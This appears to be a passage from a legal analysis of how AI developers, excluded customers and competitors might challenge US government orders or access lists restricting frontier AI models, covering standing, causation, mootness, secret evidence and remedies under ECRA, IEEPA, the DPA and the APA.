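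A due process claim depends on what the plaintiff has lost. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit decided cases brought by two Chinese companies that the Pentagon had listed as linked to China's military. The drone maker DJI lost its due process claim because it argued only that the listing had largely shut it out of its business, but it still led the world market. Hesai won because the listing automatically barred it from certain government contracts. A developer that must stop serving paying customers has a strong interest like Hesai's. An excluded customer has a weaker one, although Legion LegalTech claims a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

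In an emergency, officials may act first and hear objections afterward, as when they freeze a suspected terrorist's money before it can move. Commerce could argue that a spy could get what they need from a dangerous model in one night. That might justify giving Anthropic only 90 minutes to comply, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the evidence for 18 days. The government could argue that the company had its chance to respond when its engineers met with officials three days after the letter. Even if the company won, a court would usually order a better procedure, not the return of the model.

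### Security facts and secret evidence

Where the APA applies, judges still defer heavily to officials on the facts. For example, DJI had a Chinese government recognition that, according to a news article, brings companies subsidies and tax breaks. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) held that the Secretary of Defense could reasonably infer that DJI was receiving those benefits. DJI's denial in its lawyers' brief did not outweigh the article.

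DJI also asked why the Pentagon had not listed Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which it said had the same recognition. Garcia answered that the Pentagon had never considered them and did not have to investigate every similar company first. That reasoning would weaken a developer's complaint that it had received an order when its rivals had not. The complaint would be stronger if officials had examined a rival's model, found the same danger and issued no order.

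Even when courts defer to an agency, they may judge its decision only by the reasons the agency gave, not by reasons the government's lawyers come up with later. The Pentagon had to find that DJI "contributes" to China's defense industry, but in the public version of its report, officials had blacked out everything in that section except the heading. The trial judge upheld the finding using facts from elsewhere in the report. The D.C. Circuit reversed under this rule and sent the case back so that the trial judge could read the secret version. That judge may also decide whether DJI's lawyers can see any of it.

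IEEPA similarly allows the government to show classified evidence to the judge alone, so a developer can lose because of a document it has never read. But secret evidence supports only factual claims, such as how a foreign agency tried to obtain Mythos 5. It would not establish whether a domestic sale is an export.

### Orders that end before the case does

Commerce withdrew the June order a week after Legion LegalTech asked a court in Washington to vacate it. A court cannot decide a moot case, in which no ruling would have a practical effect, so the government can sometimes avoid review by withdrawing a restriction.

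The government must meet a demanding standard to show that lifting the order makes a lawsuit moot. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit over the No Fly List after the government had removed him from it, because officials had not shown that they wouldn't put him back for the same reasons. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the license requirement, which would help Legion or Anthropic make the same argument. A judge would still see less urgency with the order lifted.

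A challenger who needs access quickly has to ask for a preliminary injunction and show that it is likely to win, that it will suffer irreparable harm without one, and that fairness and the public interest favor relief. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic's request to pause the Pentagon's designation. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in wartime purchasing, according to MeriTalk.

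### One restriction issued three ways

Suppose the administration wants a developer to offer its new model to 40 named companies for 60 days and to nobody else, American or foreign.

If BIS does this by letter, requiring a license for every customer off the list, the court cannot ask whether the evidence supports the letter or why BIS chose those 40 companies. It can decide the constitutional claims and whether BIS plainly exceeded ECRA. On the ECRA question, a Canadian customer would probably lose, since the reading of "export" is at least arguable. The Ohio buyer has a much better argument, because no one exports anything when she logs in. But ECRA doesn't expressly forbid BIS to control domestic sales, so the government would argue that BIS violated no "specific prohibition." A judge would probably reject that defense as too technical for a power this large, though the strict standard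 makes this less certain than it would be under the APA. If the Ohio buyer won, an injunction might protect only her, since *Trump v. CASA* (2025) limits injunctions to what the plaintiffs need.

Under IEEPA, the President would declare an emergency and Treasury would issue the rule and the list. A court would be unlikely to second-guess the declaration, but it could review Treasury's rule in full, asking whether a foreigner has an interest in each sale, whether the exception for information applies, and whether Treasury explained its choices. Treasury could support its account of the threat with classified evidence, but it would probably still lose on sales to Americans for lack of a foreign interest. The court could then vacate that part of the rule for all customers and leave the limits on foreign users in place.

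If a White House official telephones the developer and reads out the 40 names, the challenger faces different obstacles. The court has no order to set aside, and the caller may not work for an agency. The developer may also say it agreed freely, so the court would first have to use the tests from the coercion cases to decide whether the call was a command. Courts can sometimes review an unwritten policy. In *Renewable NW v. Hegseth*, wind energy groups challenged the Pentagon after its reviews of new projects had gradually stopped, and the judge granted a preliminary injunction in 2026. But a statute and regulations governed those reviews, whereas no law entitles anyone to early access to a model.

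A constitutional or ultra vires claim has an advantage over an APA claim because judges can consider testimony and messages from outside the agency's record. Under the APA, they mostly confine themselves to that record, and after a telephone call there may be none. The outside evidence might show what the official said would happen if the developer refused. If it proved that the official gave an order, the remaining legal question would be fairly easy, since the government would have named no statute that allowed it.

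## Can an excluded competitor sue?

A firm left off an access list can probably get its case heard if it can prove that officials, rather than the developer, excluded it. Proving this is the main difficulty, because the developer and the government hold the evidence and have little reason to share it. The list may also expire before a judge can rule.

Developers have not challenged the limits on who may use their models. They expect to release more models and want officials' goodwill when they do, so the most likely plaintiffs are customers and would-be customers.

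### Injury, causation and redress

Federal courts may decide only real disputes, so every plaintiff needs standing. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court set out the usual test. The plaintiff must have a concrete, personal injury that has already happened or soon will. The defendant's conduct must have caused the injury, and a ruling for the plaintiff must be likely to remedy it.

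Suppose officials order a developer to close a customer's account. The customer has lost a service, the order caused the loss, and canceling the order would probably restore the service. If the developer had already closed the account over an unpaid bill, the customer could not challenge the order, even if it were just as unlawful, because canceling it would not reopen the account.

At the start of a case, the plaintiff needs only to allege facts that make standing plausible, but later it needs evidence.

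The test is also harder to meet for a plaintiff the government did not regulate directly. In May 2026, Judge Mathis wrote for a federal appeals court in *Mackinac Center for Public Policy v. United States Department of Education* that such a plaintiff faces "an uphill battle." The Education Department had let months in which borrowers made no payments count toward student loan forgiveness for public service workers. Mackinac, a nonprofit employer, argued that this gave workers less reason to stay in jobs like the ones it offered. It lost because it could not name an employee who had left, a job it had failed to fill or any money it had lost.

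### The zone of interests

A plaintiff suing under the APA must also show that its interest falls within the "zone of interests" of the statute it says the agency violated. The test comes from *Association of Data Processing Service Organizations v. Camp* (1970), in which companies that sold data processing challenged a ruling that let national banks sell it too. The Supreme Court let them sue because their interest was "arguably" one that Congress had protected by limiting what bank service companies could do.

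Later cases kept the test easy to pass. In *Clarke v. Securities Industry Association* (1987), stockbrokers objected to banks opening discount brokerage offices. The Court said the test excludes only plaintiffs whose interests are so unrelated to the statute, or so contrary to it, that Congress could not have meant to let them sue. In *Match-E-Be-Nash-She-Wish Band v. Patchak* (2012), a man challenged a casino near his home under a law on acquiring land for Indian tribes. The law did not mention neighbors, but the Court let him sue because any doubt favors the plaintiff.

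In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Court explained that the test is a matter of statutory interpretation, used to decide whether Congress gave this kind of plaintiff a right to sue, and not a constitutional limit. It added that the test is especially lenient under the APA.

In *FDA v. R.J. Reynolds Vapor Co.* (2025), the Supreme Court held, seven to two, that when the Food and Drug Administration refuses to let a manufacturer sell an e-cigarette, shops that wanted to sell it can also challenge the refusal. The tobacco law has its own review provision, but by the same logic a customer affected by an order addressed to an AI developer could challenge it.

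In *Haitian Refugee Center v. Gracey* (1987), the D.C. Circuit said that plaintiffs who claim officials had no statutory power at all need not meet the zone-of-interests test, because it would shut out most people with a good claim. For example, a law that gives no power over domestic sales is unlikely to have been written to protect domestic buyers. Lack of statutory power is the main claim left under ECRA, because Congress exempted ECRA from APA review.

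### Four possible plaintiffs

The developer has the simplest case, because an order that stops it from selling a model costs it money, and canceling the order lets it sell again. This is true even if the order is addressed to other companies. For example, Defense Secretary Hegseth's February 2026 order told defense contractors to end their dealings with Anthropic. In the lawsuit before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic showed that law firms had responded by suggesting that contractors rethink their relationship with it.

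A customer who loses access, such as the Ohio buyer in Case A, also has a real injury, even if it is small and she never had an account. In *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. NHTSA* (1990), the D.C. Circuit let would-be buyers of large cars challenge fuel economy rules that bound only the manufacturers, because the rules made such cars harder to find. Losing the chance to buy a frontier model is the same kind of harm. A business customer can usually show greater harm, such as missed deadlines or the cost of rewriting its product to use another model.

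The security firm in Case D, which was left off a list that includes its rival, can claim two injuries. It cannot buy the product, and its rival can now outcompete it. The inability to buy is the simpler claim because it does not depend on how security customers choose between suppliers.

The last possible plaintiff is a developer whose release officials hold back while a competitor sells freely. OpenAI was in roughly this position in early July 2026. Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1, according to the law firm Steptoe, a week before the reported "green light" for GPT-5.6. Such a developer could easily show lost sales, but OpenAI would have had difficulty because it had said it was complying with a request.

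Such a developer could also challenge the permission its competitor received, though that is a weaker strategy. The D.C. Circuit held that four airline unions had standing to challenge a permit the Transportation Department had given a foreign airline, but ruled against them (Tatel, Rogers and Sentelle 2018). Even if a similar suit over an AI model stopped the competitor from selling, the plaintiff's own release would still be on hold.

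### When the government helps a rival

Under the doctrine of competitor standing, courts treat a business as injured when the government exposes it to more competition, even before it loses sales.

The main modern case is *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2010). In 2009 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began to fund more embryonic stem cell research. Two scientists who worked on adult stem cells sued, arguing that Congress had barred the funding. Judge Ginsburg found that they had standing because the NIH had a fixed amount of money, more people would now apply for it, and the scientists would have to put more work into each application. He saw no reason to limit competitor standing to regulated industries, and thought it should cover anyone competing for a government benefit when officials help a rival. The scientists later lost on the merits.

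The Alaskan airline Air Excursions tried to rely on competitor standing and failed. During the pandemic, Treasury paid $30 million in payroll support to a bankrupt airline. Air Excursions claimed that the money had really gone to a new competitor, FLOAT, and that FLOAT then charged below-market fares and negotiated in bad faith over airport gate space. The trial judge found that Air Excursions had standing, but Judge Henderson (2023), writing for the D.C. Circuit in *Air Excursions LLC v. Yellen*, held that it did not.

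Under competitor standing, courts assume that more competition harms the plaintiff, but the plaintiff still has to show that the government's act increased competition. Henderson listed acts that do this by their nature, such as letting new sellers into a closed market, lifting a rival's price controls, or reimbursing a rival for its discounts. A "windfall" that only gives a rival an advantage is not enough, because the recipient can spend the money on anything. The complaint did not state what FLOAT charged, and it alleged that FLOAT's owners had used some of the money to reduce their own stake.

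The government would argue that a rival's early access to Mythos 5 doesn't let the excluded firm sue, because the rival was already in the market, officials let in no new seller, and nobody knows how the rival used the model. The firm's best reply is that a model good at finding software flaws, unlike cash, has an obvious use in a security company. Giving one of two code auditors a much faster way to audit code seems closer to paying for its discounts than to paying its wages. A judge could reasonably accept that argument, but the firm should not rely on it alone.

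An excluded firm would have a stronger case if it showed particular losses. Suppose it bids for ten audits in July and loses four, and two of those customers email that they chose the rival because it had Mythos. Those emails would supply the link that was missing in Air Excursions' complaint. It would also help if the firm had been negotiating a deal when it was excluded. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), which Mathis distinguished from Mackinac's case, a farmers' cooperative was negotiating to buy a processing plant when the President canceled a tax break for the seller, and the talks ended. The Supreme Court held that losing this "bargaining chip" was an immediate injury.

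The firm must also be able to compete. A dredging company challenged a customs letter that let foreign ships lay some of the rock around offshore wind turbines. It had ordered a vessel for the work but did not have one yet, another company had finished the project in the letter, and nothing showed that foreign ships would do the later projects. Duncan (2025), in *Great Lakes Dredge & Dock Company, L.L.C. v. Magnus*, held for the Fifth Circuit that the company could not sue because future competition must be actual or imminent, although the customs agency had argued that it could. A security firm with no customers, or with no staff able to use the model, would also be unable to sue.

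### Competing on an equal footing

Another line of cases lets a plaintiff sue over an unfair process without proving that it would have won under a fair one. Jacksonville, Florida, reserved 10 percent of its spending on city contracts for businesses owned by women and minorities. In *Northeastern Florida Chapter of the Associated General Contractors v. City of Jacksonville* (1993), the Supreme Court held that other contractors were injured because they could not compete "on an equal footing." They had to show only that they were able and ready to bid and that the rule kept them from doing so equally.

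An access list looks similar if firms can apply for it. The security firm could argue that officials judged it by a hidden standard that they did not apply to its rival, and it would not have to prove that a fair process would have let it in. But the Florida contractors claimed unequal treatment by race and sex, which the Constitution makes very hard to justify. If officials preferred the rival for its better security, the law requires only a rational reason, so the firm might establish standing and lose soon afterward.

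The list must also involve some sort of competition for places. If officials pick organizations without taking applications, no one is bidding. The firm can partly fix this by asking the developer and the government for access in writing and describing its qualifications. The government would then find it much harder to argue that the firm never wanted a place.

### A private company in the middle

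A competitor left off the list usually has a harder time showing causation than injury, because the developer cuts off access and can make its own decisions.

In *Simon v. Eastern Kentucky Welfare Rights Organization* (1976), poor people whom hospitals had turned away sued over an IRS rule that let nonprofit hospitals keep favorable tax treatment even if they gave poor patients only emergency care. The suit failed because the Court thought it speculative that the rule had caused the refusals. The hospitals might have refused anyway, and without the rule they might have given up the tax benefit rather than treat more patients for free.

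In *Lujan*, environmental groups wanted American agencies to consult wildlife officials before funding projects abroad. Four justices doubted that a ruling would help, partly because the United States supplied less than 10 percent of the money for one of the projects, which might go on without American funding. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion challenged looser rules for the drug mifepristone. They neither prescribed nor used the drug, and the Court unanimously found the link between the rules and any harm to them too speculative.

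Other plaintiffs have won even when the defendant harmed them through someone else's decision. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Fish and Wildlife Service advised another agency to keep more water in two reservoirs to protect endangered fish. Ranchers who needed the water sued the Service, and the government argued that the other agency had made the decision. The Court held that an injury counts if it comes from the "determinative or coercive effect" of the defendant's act on someone else. The other agency could have ignored the advice, but only by risking serious penalties.

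*Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025) goes further. The Environmental Protection Agency had let California require carmakers to sell fewer gasoline cars, and fuel producers sued because they would sell less fuel. The government argued that carmakers would build electric cars anyway because demand was strong. The Court held, seven to two, that the producers had standing. It relied on ordinary economic reasoning, without requiring sworn statements from carmakers, and asked why officials were defending rules they said changed nothing.

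These cases are fairly consistent if one looks at how much choice the government left the intermediary. A developer under a binding order is like the carmakers, which had a legal duty. A developer that received a polite request is closer to the hospitals in *Simon*, which had a free choice. One that received a request with a threat behind it resembles the agency in *Bennett*, which had been given only advice but would have faced consequences for ignoring it.

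*Diamond* helps excluded firms with evidence too. A developer that wants good relations with Washington is unlikely to sign an affidavit saying officials forced it to turn a customer away, but the excluded firm probably doesn't need one if the order is binding. The firm can also adapt the Court's question and ask what purpose an access list serves if it excludes only customers the developer wouldn't have served anyway. That question is less effective against a voluntary program, because officials could answer that they were only advising the developer on choices it had to make anyway.

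### The Legion LegalTech suit

Only one customer is publicly known to have tested any of this. On June 23, 2026, Legion LegalTech, the San Jose firm in Case C, sued the United States in federal court in Washington. The defendants included Commerce Secretary Lutnick but not Anthropic.

Legion had been building Fable 5 into its drafting and case-management products. Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* reports that Legion told the court it had lost the tool at the center of its development "instantaneously," and that each day under the order idled its engineers. Legion claimed that the order exceeded ECRA, IEEPA and the APA, MLex reported. It also argued that no existing export classification covered a model hosted in the cloud. It asked the court to vacate the order and grant a preliminary injunction in the meantime.

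Legion addressed the intermediary problem in one sentence, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* (2026): "Anthropic took no independent action to restrict Legion's access." Legion's point was that the company had only obeyed under threat of enforcement. That is certainly right about Legion's developers in Canada, whom the order covered by its terms. The argument is less simple for Legion's American staff, since the order did not require Anthropic to cut them off. Still, a shutdown for everyone was predictable, because Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities apart. Anthropic also restored Fable a day after Commerce withdrew the order, which is strong evidence that the order caused the shutdown.

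Legion's competitive harm was harder to identify. It argued that no firm could recover the market position it lost during a suspension, but its direct rivals had lost access to Fable too. Only firms that had built on another developer's models gained from the shutdown. Legion didn't need competitor standing, because its contract and idle engineers were enough to show injury.

No court ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The firm, which represented Legion, quotes its lawyer Diana Shutzer as saying that until policymakers set clear rules, every company building on American AI faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption." That is an advocate's view, but the case left open whether ECRA covers hosted access and whether a customer may sue over such an order. A plaintiff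 that withdraws this early can normally sue again, so Legion probably could if Commerce restored the order.

### Harms that end before a court can rule

A plaintiff needs a live dispute at every stage of the case, not only on the day it sues. Otherwise the case is moot.

Access limits tend to end well before the government has to answer a complaint, which it normally has 60 days to do. Commerce withdrew the June order a week after Legion sued, and GPT-5.6 was limited for about 12 days before the reported green light.

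Withdrawing a restriction does not by itself make a case moot, as the No Fly List case showed, but it does if the government is unlikely to impose the restriction again. In *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (D.C. Cir. 2007), the State Department had been refusing export licenses to an arms maker. During the appeal, the Department dropped that policy and promised to judge each application individually. The court saw no reason to expect the policy to return, so it dismissed the appeal and vacated the trial court's opinion. That left undecided the broader question of whether courts can review such refusals under the APA.

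A judge would probably see more risk of repetition with the June order, since Lutnick reserved the right to restore it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was clearly live, because the Pentagon never rescinded Hegseth's order to contractors and its lawyer would not agree at an early hearing to an injunction against it.

Officials might also replace one limit with another. After the Supreme Court agreed to hear the challenge in the Jacksonville case, the city replaced its ordinance with one that still favored some bidders. The Court decided the case anyway because the new ordinance hurt the contractors in the same basic way. If Commerce withdrew a letter and the same companies then got early access through a voluntary list, an excluded firm could argue that its case should also continue.

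Courts make another exception for disputes that are too short to finish and likely to recur for the same plaintiff. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), a veteran-owned small business challenged how the government had awarded contracts. The Supreme Court decided the case even though the work was complete, because the contracts had lasted less than two years and the company would bid on similar ones. A 60-day list is short enough. The security firm would still have to show that officials were likely to leave it off again, and being left off two lists in a row would be good evidence.

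### The security firm's case under each power

Whether the security firm's suit in Case D survives depends on which power officials used.

If BIS uses ECRA to require a developer to get a license before serving anyone not on a list, the developer has no real choice about excluding a competitor, and the competitor has standing as a would-be buyer. Its claim has to meet the very strict standard for review outside the APA, but it has a good argument, since a sale between Americans is not an export.

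The June letters, by contrast, required a license only for foreign persons, so Anthropic never needed permission to serve a firm staffed by citizens. If that firm sued over its absence from the June 26 list, the government would answer that Anthropic, not the government, had excluded it. In June the firm could have replied that Anthropic was unable to check nationality. Anthropic may now collect citizenship data, so that reply would be weaker next time, and the firm might have no case against the government. If it hired one analyst on a work visa, a license rule would apply to that analyst, and the firm would at least have standing to challenge that restriction.

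Under IEEPA, Treasury would probably issue a rule prohibiting transactions in the model except with listed firms. Such a ban normally binds both sides of a deal, so the security firm would itself be a regulated party and would have a straightforward claim to standing. It should also pass the zone-of-interests test, because Congress limited IEEPA to property with a foreign interest, and a domestic buyer has an obvious stake in that limit. The firm would get full APA review and would probably win.

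Under the DPA, causation depends on what the order leaves the developer free to do. If Commerce forbids sales to anyone off the list, causation is easy to show. If the order only reserves 60 percent of server capacity for listed operators, the developer still decides who gets the rest. An excluded firm would then have to show that it lost service because capacity ran short, for example with a notice from the developer giving the reservation as the reason. If the developer turned the firm away while servers stood idle, the firm would have a problem like that of the patients in *Simon*, who could not show that the government's action caused hospitals to refuse them.

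Of the three statutes, the DPA gives the firm its best zone-of-interests argument, because Congress limited control of the civilian market to protect civilian buyers and told the President to give small businesses a fair share of allocated materials. The firm could also claim that Commerce skipped the required public comment period. *Lujan* makes it easier to show redress for such claims, because a plaintiff with a real stake need not prove that comments would have changed the agency's decision.

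If the list is voluntary, an excluded firm has to prove that the developer would otherwise have let it in, and that an official objected to that firm in particular, which is the kind of link the plaintiffs in *Murthy* could not prove. It also has to prove that the developer gave way because it feared the consequences, not because it agreed.

The firm's case would be strong if the developer had approved it, told it so, and then removed it the day after a call from the White House, because a judge could infer causation from the timing. If the developer had never answered the firm's application, the firm could not show that anyone in government had heard of it, and a judge would probably dismiss the suit.

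The firm would also need to identify a law that officials had broken. EO 14409 gives it no rights. It could argue that the list is in effect a rule that agencies issued without public comment, that officials exceeded their powers, or that they punished it for its speech. The speech claim would be the easiest to bring, but only for a firm with some reason to think it was excluded for its views.

### Getting evidence about a secret list

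A firm knows when it has been excluded but rarely knows who excluded it or why, and courts have not been sympathetic to plaintiffs in that position.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and human rights groups believed that the government was intercepting their calls with foreign contacts. The Supreme Court dismissed the suit, five to four, because they could not show that officials had targeted those contacts. It also rejected a proposal that the government tell the judge privately whether it was intercepting the calls, since the plaintiffs had to prove standing themselves. In *Kareem v. Haspel* (2021), an American journalist who had survived five attacks in Syria claimed to be on a secret list of targets. The D.C. Circuit found it no more than possible that the United States was responsible for the attacks.

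An excluded company has an easier time than either, because its injury is not in doubt and private businesses hold much of the evidence. Before suing, it can look for:

- the developer's own messages, especially any that mention government approval;
- announcements by rivals, which may be keen to advertise early access;
- letters from customers explaining why they went elsewhere;
- a written answer, or a refusal to answer, from the agency it asked for access.

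Freedom of Information Act requests may eventually help, but given Protect Democracy's experience, a firm shouldn't expect an answer in time for its own case.

Once it has sued, the firm can ask the judge to let it gather evidence only on standing, including through a subpoena to the developer. Judges often allow this if the request is narrow. A request for every message between the White House and the developer about this one firm is much more likely to succeed than a request for the whole list. The government might respond that the messages are privileged or reveal state secrets. That claim is plausible for an assessment of what a model can do to a power grid, but much less plausible for an email turning down a company.

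If the case goes ahead under the APA, the agency must file the record behind its decision, which can reveal more than the agency would like. In Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, the government filed the entire record on the court's public docket, and it contained little reasoning.

### What a win would bring

If the security firm won, the court would probably not put it on the list. The agency could normally decide again after the court canceled its decision, and it might then exclude the firm for a better reason. That possibility doesn't defeat standing, because in *FEC v. Akins* (1998) the Supreme Court let voters sue even though the agency might reach the same result on other grounds.

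If the court cancels the whole restriction, the developer may sell to the firm but does not have to. It is not a defendant, so the judge cannot order it to do business with anyone. The developer might open the model to all, keep its existing partners or withdraw the model altogether. Withdrawal would still help with one of the firm's injuries, since the rival would lose its advantage. The Supreme Court accepted in *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984) that a court can cure unequal treatment by taking the benefit away from everyone, although a security firm that sued to get a better tool might find that remedy inadequate.

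The firm could not recover its lost profits from the government, because the APA does not allow money damages. A company with a net worth of up to $7 million and no more than 500 employees can sometimes make the government pay its legal fees, but only if it wins a ruling and the government's position was not substantially justified. Under *Buckhannon v. West Virginia* (2001), a plaintiff whose suit prompts officials to change course without a ruling does not count as winning. The government can therefore avoid both a ruling and the fees by withdrawing a restriction early, leaving the company to pay its own lawyers.

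A quick preliminary injunction would usually help the firm more than a final judgment a year later, when the model in dispute would probably be out of date. To get one, the firm would need its evidence ready within days of losing access. A written explanation from the official who excluded it would supply much of that evidence, which may be one reason the present program does not provide one.
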